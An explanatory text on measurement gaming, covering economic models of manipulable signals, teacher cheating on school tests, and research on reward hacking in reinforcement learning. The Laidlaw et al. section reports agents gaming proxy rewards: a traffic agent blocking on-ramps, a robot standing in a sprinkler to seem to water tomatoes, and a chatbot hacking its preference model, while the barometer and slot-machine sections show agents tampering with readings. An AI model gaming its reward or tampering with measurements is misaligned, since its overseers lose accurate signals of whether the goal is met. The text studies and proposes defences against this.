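| 4 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 8 |

At stakes of 2, the reading measures gaming ability and the goal equally well, but at stakes of 4 it mostly measures gaming ability.

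An agent's stakes also rise when more people use the same measurement. Frankel and Kartik point out that showing an action to additional observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. Suppose a bank's use of a credit score creates stakes of 1. If landlords start using the score too and add another 1, its correlation with creditworthiness falls from 0.82 to 0.67 for the bank as well.

The figures change if gaming ability is related to the goal. In a follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik suggest that the correlation is probably positive for school tests, because richer families can provide both good schooling and test preparation. It may be negative for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. At stakes of 4, a correlation of 0.5 between gaming ability and the goal raises the reading's correlation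 with the goal from 0.44 to 0.74. A correlation of −0.5 lowers it to zero, because worse sellers push their readings up more, which cancels the better sellers' real advantage.

A natural experiment in Brazil suggests that raising the stakes of a test can make its scores more informative. Similar students took the same standardised test, some as a low-stakes check on their schools and others as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on the results, reports that the gap between rich and poor students was larger when the stakes were high, possibly because rich students prepared more. But the high-stakes scores were also better predictors of how students later did at university. Whatever helped students prepare for the test seems to have helped them afterwards too. Someone who wants to measure talent apart from preparation might still prefer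 the low-stakes test.

A measurement can become less informative even when everyone can game it equally well. If a test has a maximum mark and pupils all inflate their scores enough, many reach the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. When the result is only pass or fail, people in Horowitz and Rosenfeld's model move just far enough to reach the boundary, and only if passing is worth the effort.

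### When the observer discounts the reading

So far, the agent's reward has depended directly on the reading. But an observer who knows about the gaming will give the reading less weight, which makes gaming less worthwhile.

Suppose the observer's estimate of the goal rises by β for each unit of the reading, and people care about the estimate. The push is then s × β × a. The best linear weight is the covariance of goal and reading divided by the variance of the reading:

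β = 1 / (1.25 + 0.25s²β²)

β appears on both sides because the weight affects the gaming and the gaming affects the best weight. At stakes of 4 the equation becomes

β(1.25 + 4β²) = 1

Its solution is β = 0.47, which gives a correlation of 0.69. Discounting recovers a good part of what gaming destroyed:

| Stakes | Correlation if the reward follows the reading | Observer's weight β | Correlation with that weight |
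|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

An observer who doesn't know the formula might find this weight by trial and error, fitting a new rule to each year's data. At stakes of 4, she would start with 0.80, the right weight when nobody games. That would cause so much gaming that the next fit would give 0.26. People would then mostly stop gaming, and the next three fits would give 0.66, 0.34 and 0.59. The swings would slowly shrink as the weight approached 0.47. If the stakes are above about 5.6 in this example, the swings never die out.

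### Committing to a lower weight

A weight such as 0.47 is called a fixed point because it is the best response to the gaming it causes. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight for an observer who can commit to a linear rule in advance is positive but lower than any positive fixed point.

In the paper's numerical example, which has no measurement error, the fixed-point weight is 0.68 and the best weight to commit to is 0.59. Once people have responded to 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would suit the data they produce. The observer has to keep the weight at 0.59 anyway, because people would game more if they expected her to raise it.

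Underusing the data slightly lowers the observer's mean squared error, which has two parts. The first is the error that would remain even if she made the best linear use of the readings, and the second comes from giving them the wrong weight. At the fixed point the second part is zero, its minimum, so lowering the weight slightly hardly affects it. But the lower weight also reduces gaming, which noticeably lowers the first part.

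In the standard example with stakes of 4, the best committed weight is 0.40. Lowering the weight from 0.47 to 0.40 reduces the first part from 0.53 to 0.47 and raises the second from 0 to 0.03, so the total falls from 0.53 to 0.50. The correlation rises from 0.69 to 0.73.

That gain is modest. Most of the benefit comes from discounting the readings at all. An observer who keeps the weight of 0.80 that suits honest readings has a mean squared error of 1.84, even if she corrects for the average push. That is worse than the error of 1 she would get by ignoring the readings and guessing the mean for everyone.

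In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best committed weight is always at least 79% of the fixed point when gaming ability is uncorrelated with the natural action. Commitment can matter far more when the two are strongly negatively correlated. In some such cases, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is close to perfect.

A dominant search engine can commit to giving little weight to features that website owners easily manipulate, but a bank with many competitors would lose business if it ignored information that its rivals use. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and suggest that admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more.

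Their advice also depends on what the observer wants. If gaming ability is valuable, as the Brazilian results suggest it might be for universities, a steeper rule can be better. If, as in their example, gaming ability is uncorrelated with the natural action and manipulability is 1, a steeper rule is better once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the observer wants to match. An employer who benefits from the extra effort may also want a higher weight.

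### Limiting the departure from ordinary behaviour

Effort does little to limit an agent that can change a reading very easily, as a computer program might. The agent's designer can instead limit how far its behaviour departs from some ordinary behaviour under which the proxy and the goal are known to be correlated.

Call each combination of a goal value and a reading a case. Let P(x) be the probability of case x under ordinary behaviour and Q(x) its probability under the new behaviour. The χ² divergence (chi-squared) measures the departure:

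χ² = sum over all cases of (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

It is zero if the two behaviours produce the same cases equally often. A case that was rare under ordinary behaviour but becomes common adds a lot to it, because the formula divides by P(x).

Now measure the goal and the reading in standard deviations from their ordinary means, and write g and m for the results. Let ρ be their ordinary correlation. The part of the goal that the reading doesn't predict is

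e = g − ρm

Under ordinary behaviour e has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Under the new behaviour,

average g = ρ × average m + average e

The danger is that the agent raises the reading by moving towards cases where e is very negative, meaning that the goal is much worse than the reading suggests. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how negative the average of e can become. It states that a sum of products is never larger in size than the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. Since e averages zero under P,

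average e = sum of (Q(x) − P(x)) × e(x)

Writing each term as √P(x) × e(x) times (Q(x) − P(x)) / √P(x), the summed squares are 1 − ρ² for the first factor and χ² for the second. The average of e is therefore at least −√((1 − ρ²)χ²), and

gain in goal ≥ ρ × gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)

In the standard example, ρ² is 0.8. If the average reading rises by one standard deviation, the goal rises by at least 0.89 − √(0.2χ²) standard deviations. This lower bound is positive as long as χ² is below 4.

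One standard deviation of the reading is 1.12. The table compares several ways of raising the average reading by that amount, assuming normal distributions as before:

| How the average reading rises by 1.12 | χ² | Guaranteed gain in goal | Actual gain in goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent seeks out cases with higher honest readings | 1.7 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| The agent raises every goal by 1.12 | 2.5 | 0.19 | 1.12 |
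| The agent pushes every reading by 1.12 | 147 | none | 0 |
| The agent sets every reading to 1.12 | infinite | none | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same readings, but the push requires a much larger departure. Ordinary goals have a standard deviation of 1, so raising them by 1.12 produces fairly familiar cases, while pushing errors by the same amount produces cases that used to be very rare, because ordinary errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5. A limit on χ² therefore restricts tampering more than improvement here, even though the designer never observes the goal while the agent acts.

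Every case in the last row has a reading of exactly 1.12. Any exact value on a continuous scale has probability zero under ordinary behaviour, and χ² divides by that probability, so it is infinite.

With only two possible readings, a hard intervention can leave χ² finite. In the school, 5% of the children without a fever get a high reading anyway, so the lamps make a familiar combination common, and χ² is about 17. The average reading rises by 2.5 standard deviations. For a rise of that size, the guarantee holds only up to a χ² of about 9, so it does not cover the lamps. With a better thermometer, tampering departs further from the ordinary pattern. If only 1% of healthy children got a high reading, χ² would be about 89. If none did, χ² would be infinite, because the lamps would create a combination nobody had seen, a healthy child with a high reading.

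The new readings can be good even when χ² is infinite. In the standard example, the nurse who writes down each child's exact temperature produces an infinite χ², because honest readings almost never equal the goal exactly. The old correlation can't be used to show that her record is perfect.

### Training an agent under such a limit

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. The designer usually can't write down the true reward, so the agent learns from a proxy. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the base policy is a reasonable existing one, such as a model of how people drive.

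An r-correlated proxy is a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking is defined as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition separates a good proxy that fails when optimised from a reward that was never related to the goal.

Their theorem has a slightly different form from the inequality above, because it predicts the proxy from the goal instead of the goal from the proxy:

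gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

In the standard example, with a proxy gain of 1, this guarantee holds until χ² reaches 5 instead of 4. No guarantee based only on r, χ² and the proxy gain can hold beyond that point. To see why, suppose the error equals 1.12 in one case out of six and −0.22 in the others, instead of being normally distributed. It still has mean 0 and variance 0.25. An agent that selects only the cases with the large error has a χ² of exactly 5, and it raises the average reading by one standard deviation without raising the goal.

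The theorem suggests a training method. The agent maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², and the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is higher. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five simulated environments:

- Traffic: a few automated cars influence the flow of traffic. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys.
- Pandemic: the agent chooses how strict a lockdown should be. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
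- Blood glucose: the agent gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of health.
- Chatbot: a language model learns from the scores of a small model of human preferences. A larger preference model stands in for the true reward.
- Tomatoes: a robot waters plants in a grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

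The traffic agent learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up the cars already on the motorway and leaves the others waiting indefinitely. In every environment the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone made the true reward worse. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
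|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not trained |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five environments. It also closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose environments, but only 11% in the pandemic environment. The tomato robot trained with the penalty did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the last column isn't a strict upper limit.

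These results probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are. The table reports each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength that way. The chatbot's "true" reward is also a proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack it too. Only the tomato robot clearly tampers with a measurement in the sense used here. The traffic agent resembles the Soviet nail factories because it does raise average speed but sacrifices something the proxy leaves out.

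### Which departures to penalise

Developers who train language models on human preferences already use a similar penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's responses and the old one's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for changing both the divergence and what it compares.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of Q(x) / P(x) over the new behaviour, while χ² averages the ratio itself, minus one. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as about 7 under KL and 999 under χ². The χ² penalty is therefore much larger for nonsense that the old model would almost never have written. It did at least slightly better than KL in most of the comparisons, although the best result for the pandemic came from a KL penalty.

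Whether the penalty compares actions or the situations the agent reaches made a larger difference in some environments. Penalising unusual actions doesn't prevent unusual outcomes, because small changes in action can accumulate. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses nearly the same actions as the base policy, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. In the glucose environment, penalties that compared actions gave a true reward no better than the base policy's, while penalties that compared how often the agent reaches each situation did much better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general. They expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for systems that hold long conversations or use tools, although the two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response.

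Nobody can calculate the χ² divergence between the two policies exactly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to tell the policies' behaviour apart and estimate χ² from its output. The theorem's guarantee applies to the true χ², so it could fail if an agent found situations where the estimate was too low.

The theorem also requires the agent to avoid any combination of situation and action that the base policy never produces. This condition rules out the worst kinds of tampering, but also any solution that relies on a new combination. Even when an agent meets the condition, the guarantee can be too weak to justify changing the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. A designer who follows the guarantee strictly would then keep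 the base policy.

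## Test scores in schools

Pupils often sit more than one test of the same subject. If someone interferes with one, an inspector can use another to work out how closely the affected scores still track what pupils know.

Let G be what a pupil knows about the subject, A the answers she gives, and M the score on her record:

G → A → M

A teacher who wants a higher score can act at three places on this graph:

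| What the teacher does | Variable she changes | What happens to the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches the subject | G | Both survive |
| Coaches pupils for the particular test | A | Both survive, but A gains another cause |
| Alters answer sheets or marks | M | G → A survives; A → M disappears for every altered entry |

Coaching includes drilling the kinds of question that come up every year. Coached pupils' answers usually still depend partly on what they know, but if a teacher hands out the answers in advance, pupils give the same answers whatever they know. Much test preparation falls between teaching and coaching. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) sorts kinds of test preparation by whether the gains they produce are likely to be real or inflated.

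The last row explains why Manheim and Garrabrant call grades useless if a teacher changes all of them, but only less useful if she changes some. A changed grade no longer depends on what the pupil knows, while the others still do. We can use the formulas for partial interventions to calculate how much usefulness is lost if we know how many grades the teacher changed and how. An inspector usually doesn't know that, but may have a second test.

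### Measuring the loss with a second test

Let T be a test of the same knowledge that nobody has touched:

T = G + E

Here E is the second test's error. Assume it is independent of the pupils' knowledge, of the first test's error and of anything anyone did to the first test. Then the covariance of M with T equals the covariance of M with G, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

corr(M, T) = corr(M, G) × corr(G, T)

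The same equation holds for the altered score M′. If the spread of knowledge hasn't changed, corr(G, T) is the same in both equations and cancels when we divide one by the other:

corr(M′, T) / corr(M, T) = corr(M′, G) / corr(M, G)

The right side is the surviving share of the score's correlation with knowledge. The inspector can calculate it without observing what any pupil knows, because the left side contains only scores.

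In the table, both tests follow the standard example, and four different actions raise the average first score by 1:

| Action | Average on first test | Average on second test | Correlation between the tests | Correlation of first test with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Teaching adds 1 to everyone's knowledge | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Coaching adds 1 to everyone's first score | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
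| Coaching adds 2 to the first scores of a random half | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Someone changes a random half of the first scores to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In the last row the correlation between the tests falls to 44% of its old value, and so does the correlation with knowledge.

This check can't detect coaching that raises every student's score on the first test by the same amount, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change correlations. Such coaching shows only in the averages, where the first test rises and the second doesn't. An inspector therefore needs to compare both the correlations and the averages.

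The ratio can also mislead. Suppose good teaching helps the weakest pupils most and halves the variance of knowledge. The correlation between the tests then falls from 0.80 to 0.67, a ratio of 0.83, even though nobody has tampered with anything. The first test still keeps 91% of its correlation with knowledge. If the two tests share a source of error, such as a reward for fast reading, they can remain correlated even after the first has stopped correlating with knowledge.

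### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. Pupils took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test, every May. Staff then "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a legitimate reason to alter the sheets. Jacob and Levitt had the pupils' answers to every question from 1993 to 2000, but not the answer sheets, so they couldn't look for erasures.

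They combined two signs of cheating. One is a large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year. Knowledge partly lasts until the next test, but altering this year's sheet does nothing for next year's answers. The other sign is a strange pattern of answers, which they measured in four ways:

- an improbable block of identical answers to consecutive questions
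- a high overall correlation between the answers of different pupils
- a correlation that is very high on some questions and ordinary on the rest
- pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Large swings in scores and suspicious answers can each arise by chance. If nobody cheated, the two should be only weakly related, and in most classes they were. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, large swings suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in ordinary classes to estimate how many large swings this group would have had without cheating, and attributed the excess to cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests in a given year.

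The true figure is probably higher. Jacob and Levitt tested the method by altering answers in the data. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the cheating only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it detected the cheating a little over half the time. They also simulated a good teacher who produced the same gain as in the second case, and the method flagged that teacher only 2% of the time.

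Cheating also became more common in low-scoring classes when the stakes rose. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon required pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score before they could move up. In a class one standard deviation below the average, one of these policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, compared with a base rate of 1.1%. A class one standard deviation above the average showed no significant change.

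### Retesting the suspects

In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the official test, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version that covered the same content. The staff guarded the answer sheets closely, so the teachers under suspicion had no chance to alter them.

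The next table shows each main group's average gain since spring 2001 on the official test and on the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Classes | Reading, official | Reading, retest | Maths, official | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
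| Random choice (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes most strongly suspected of cheating lost more than half of their reading gain. The randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points, which suggests that pupils making less effort on a retest that didn't count explains little of the drop. Classes with large gains and ordinary answers lost nothing in reading and little in maths, which suggests that lucky classes returning to normal doesn't explain it either.

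The pupils in the second row did worst. Their official gains looked slightly better than average, but by the retest they had made only about half a year's progress. Someone looking only for exceptionally high scores would have missed these classes.

The maths results are less clear, since the prime suspects still had above-average gains on the retest. Jacob and Levitt suggest that some of these classes had made real gains, since large gains were one reason for choosing them. They also retested all three maths sections even when they suspected only one.

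Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a drop in scores on the retest. Blocks of identical answers are more striking but predicted much less. Pupils who answer from their own knowledge usually do better on easy questions than on hard ones. Someone who fills in correct answers without regard to difficulty raises the score but breaks that pattern.

In 29 classes, scores fell by more than a full school year on average, and the school system investigated those classes. *Rotten Apples* reports that the school system used the retests to start disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff.

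### Gains that appear on only one test

A retest of this kind catches altered answer sheets but can miss coaching, because drilling for the Iowa test also helps on another version of it. To detect coaching, the second test has to use different kinds of questions on the same subject.

American researchers often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for them or their teachers. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared NAEP with the Texas state test. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and its results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions each year, and the next year's were very similar.

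Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. If both tests measured the same knowledge, only about 30% to 40% of the gain on the state test was real. Even that part was hardly specific to Texas, because reading scores rose by similar amounts across the country. In fourth-grade maths, Texas clearly outperformed the nation on NAEP, but its gains on the state test were still much larger.

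The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between black and white pupils. The gap grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test, where by 1998 it was only about half as large. Klein and colleagues thought it plausible that schools with many poor and minority pupils did more test preparation, but they had no direct evidence that this caused the difference.

The study was part of a decade of RAND research on high-stakes testing, including work by Daniel Koretz. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* examined how much of the large gains on Kentucky's state test reflected real learning, and Klein and colleagues cite Koretz's work among the evidence that score inflation occurs in several places. Some of Kentucky's gains may have reflected real learning, since the state's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP also rose between 1994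 and 1998. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that this rise remained after a researcher adjusted for pupils the state had excluded from the test.

### Could the tests simply cover different things?

A state may teach topics that NAEP doesn't examine. What pupils learn about those topics could raise their state scores without changing their NAEP scores, and anyone comparing the averages would mistake this learning for inflation. Klein and colleagues didn't compare the two tests' content in detail, so they can't rule this out. They quote the education researcher Robert Linn, who says that diverging trends don't prove NAEP right and the state test misleading.

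They reply that Texas officials claimed an improvement in achievement, not just in performance on one set of questions. A national panel chose NAEP's content to reflect what pupils should know, and reading in Texas can't be very different from reading elsewhere. If most of a gain disappears when the questions change, the broad claim is doubtful even if pupils did learn something narrower. But this doesn't show that the missing 60% to 70% of the gain measures coaching or cheating.

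This objection applies less to the correlation ratio. Topics that appear only on the second test act as part of that test's error, and their effect cancels out of the ratio as long as it is unrelated to the first score and to the tampering. That condition fails if teachers drop those topics to make room for the ones on the state test.

Klein and colleagues measured correlations for about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who sat three other tests a few weeks after the state one. They did this only once, so nobody can calculate the ratio of new correlations to old ones. For individual pupils, the state maths test had a correlation of 0.46 with another maths test, somewhat below the 0.53 to 0.57 that the three other tests had with one another. For school averages, the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another, but only −0.07 to 0.21 with the state tests.

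Coaching that differs between schools could produce this pattern. In the standard example, suppose that differences between schools account for a tenth of the variance in knowledge. Suppose also that each school coaches all its pupils equally, but the amount of coaching varies between schools with variance 0.2. The correlation between the two tests then falls only from 0.80 to 0.74 among pupils, but from nearly 1 to 0.58 among the averages of large schools. If weaker schools also coach more, the correlation among school averages can drop to zero while the correlation among pupils stays near 0.7. Klein and colleagues didn't measure coaching, and they warn against drawing conclusions from 20 schools that don't represent the state.

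### Marks just above the pass line in New York

New York's pupils must pass exams called the Regents to graduate from high school. Until 2012, teachers marked these exams in the pupils' own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. The main pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100.

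The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each mark, leaving out the marks near the pass lines. Compared with the curve, fewer pupils had marks just below the lines and more had marks at or just above them. From the size of this excess, they estimated that teachers had raised 43.9% of the marks that were close enough to a pass line to be lifted over it, or about 6% of all marks. Stanford Graduate School of Education reports that a 65 was five times as common as a 64 in English and 14 times as common in history.

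Neither comparison with a second test would easily detect this. If marks have a standard deviation of 15 and teachers raise 6% of them by an average of three points, the overall average rises by about 0.2 points and the new marks correlate with the old ones at above 0.99. Almost all the distortion is at the pass mark of 65. Suppose 100 pupils would have received each mark from 60 to 65, and teachers raise 44 of the 100 at each failing mark to exactly 65. Then 320 pupils have a 65, and 220 of them, or 69%, earned a failing mark.

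The state's reforms are good evidence that the bulge came from the marking. In 2011 it told schools to stop re-marking exams that fell just short, and the manipulation dropped by about 80%. In 2012 it gave the marking to teachers from other schools, and the manipulation disappeared.

Unlike in Chicago, pressure on schools doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. Teachers raised 60% of the marks within reach before the federal and city governments began to judge schools by these exams, and 42% afterwards. In a randomised experiment, the rate was 41% in schools offered bonuses for better results and 44% in the others. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to save pupils from the consequences of failing.

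To find out whether raising marks helped pupils, they used the timing of the reforms in a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes change in a group that a reform affects and in one that it doesn't. Raising a mark over the line increased a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but reduced the chance of taking the courses and exams for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points.

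The altered mark therefore changed real outcomes. It did not change what the pupil knew on the day of the exam, but it could affect what she learned afterwards. A pupil who fails may have to retake the course, and may learn the material the second time. One whose teacher raises her mark to a pass moves on without learning it, which is how Dee and colleagues explain the fall in advanced work. For a pupil close to dropping out, getting the diploma may matter more than learning the algebra she missed.

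Studies elsewhere have also found both benefits and harms. Dee and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which inflated marks added between half a year and a year of education, and an American one in which pupils from middle schools with cheating were more likely to drop out of high school. Their own estimates come from comparing pupils within one system, so they can't capture effects on the system as a whole. If teachers inflate marks widely enough, the diploma may become a weaker signal of what its holders know, even for those who passed without help.

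## How a learning agent mistakes a reading it has set for evidence

An agent that pursues a goal may set the reading because it has learned that good outcomes follow high readings and doesn't distinguish readings it caused from other readings. It uses P(goal | reading), the probability of the goal given an observed reading, where it needs P(goal | do(reading)), the probability of the goal when the agent sets the reading. An agent rewarded for the reading itself doesn't make this mistake, because setting the reading earns the reward, and neither does a teacher who alters a mark knowing that the pupil has learned nothing from the change.

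### The dog and the barometer

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, used a small simulated problem to test whether standard learning algorithms make this error. A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. In each period the air pressure is high or low with equal probability, but the dog can't see it. Sun follows high pressure 90% of the time, and rain follows low pressure 90% of the time. The dog can see the current weather and a barometer, which shows the pressure correctly 90% of the time. The barometer has a button that makes it read high in the next period, whatever the pressure.

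The dog can wait, press the button, leave with a coat or leave without one. Waiting and pressing each have a reward of −1. Leaving ends the episode with one of these rewards:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

Each period of delay also reduces the value of later rewards by 5%.

The barometer measures the pressure, and the pressure affects the weather on the walk. After a natural high reading, the pressure is high with probability 0.9, so

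P(sun | high) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and leaving without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. Pressing the button leaves the chance of high pressure at 0.5, so

P(sun | do(high)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

and leaving without a coat is worth 0.

The best strategy is to wait for a natural high reading. The wait averages one period, so the mean reward is 5.12 − 1 = 4.12, ignoring the discount for delay. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low gets 5.12 in the half of cases that start with a high reading and −1 in the other half, for a mean of 2.06. It would do better to leave at once and wear the coat when the reading is low, which gives 3.48.

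Ashton trained two algorithms on the problem, ten times each. DQN (Deep Q-Network) estimates the value of each action in each situation, using stored past experience. A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjusts its current policy using only recent experience with that policy. In a second experiment, the pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next.

| Experiment and method | Mean reward, pressure visible | Mean reward, pressure hidden | Strategy learned with pressure hidden |
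|---|---|---|---|
| First, DQN | 5.39 | 2.05 | Press if the reading is low (10 of 10 runs) |
| First, A2C | 4.80 | 4.15 | Wait if the reading is low (10 of 10) |
| Second, DQN | 4.60 | 0.87 | Press if the reading is low (8 of 10), or press unless the reading is high and the sun is out (2 of 10) |
| Second, A2C | 4.58 | 3.58 | Follow the barometer, but wait if it reads low in sunshine (10 of 10) |

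DQN did slightly better than A2C when the dog could see the pressure, so it was not simply the weaker learner. It failed only when the dog had to rely on a reading that the dog could also set.

Persistent pressure makes the error worse because a low reading then also helps predict pressure in the next period. After a low reading, the chance of high pressure one period later is 30%, and the chance of sun on a walk taken then is 34%. A dog that presses the button overwrites this good forecast of rain. If it then leaves without a coat, it can expect −1 − 2.56 = −3.56, whereas leaving at once with the coat would bring 1.84.

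### Why DQN pressed the button

The dog's observations didn't include its own previous action, so a high reading looked the same whether or not the dog had pressed the button. Ashton hypothesizes that DQN's memory mixed natural high readings with those forced by the button, so that good walks after natural readings raised the estimated value of forced ones. DQN also learns off-policy, meaning it estimates the value of a policy other than the one that produced the data. A2C learns on-policy, so if its current policy never presses the button, every high reading in its recent experience is natural.

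The mixing can be worked out. If a share q of the high readings at which the dog leaves without a coat are forced, the average reward for leaving is 5.12(1 − q). Pressing at a low reading then appears to be worth

−1 + 0.95 × 5.12(1 − q)

Its true value is −1, so any mixing with natural readings makes it look higher. But it looks better than leaving with the coat, which is worth 1.84, only if q is below about 42%. A dog that always presses at low readings forces half of its high ones, which puts q at 50%. Mixing alone therefore explains the result only if the memory also contained enough experience from before the dog settled on pressing.

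Another difference between the algorithms may matter as much. DQN values a press by adding the reward for pressing to its estimate for the next situation, "the barometer reads high", and that estimate includes all the natural high readings. A2C in its usual form adds up the rewards received over several steps, so it credits a press followed by a walk with about −1, even if it has no record of the press. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) shows that when an agent can't observe everything relevant, its value estimates can depend on how heavily they rely on the estimate for the next situation. The paper isn't about the barometer, but it proposes using the difference between such value estimates to detect missing information. Training a version of DQN on complete returns would help to separate this explanation from Ashton's.

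Ashton used default settings and small networks, and he cautions that A2C's success could be an artefact of the environment. Adding past readings and actions to the dog's observations might solve the problem, because the dog could then learn separate values for natural and forced high readings. But he warns that in real applications an action's effects may last longer than any history the designer thinks to include.

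### Models that learn from their own outputs

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related error in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Such a model becomes an agent when it carries out the action it predicts an expert would take.

Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records the choice is an effect of the prize's location, so it works as a perfect measurement of it:

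P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose. It has no information about the location, so it picks each box with probability 0.5. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The correct figure is

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 0.5

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent sees afterwards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to":

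after watching an expert: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

after acting oneself: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The factor for the action drops out, as the thermometer's factor did under the lamp. The agent may learn from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it chose that action.

A second example shows how the error can outweigh real evidence. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A slightly unreliable expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should reduce the chance that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's raises that chance to 33%, because the choice counts six to one in favour and the loss only three to one against, so it becomes more likely to play machine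 3 again despite losing.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The agent that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, and in one of these it played the same bad machine 19 times. In all three of the other runs, the agent treated its choices as interventions and ended up mostly playing the best machine. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the calculation doesn't depend on them.

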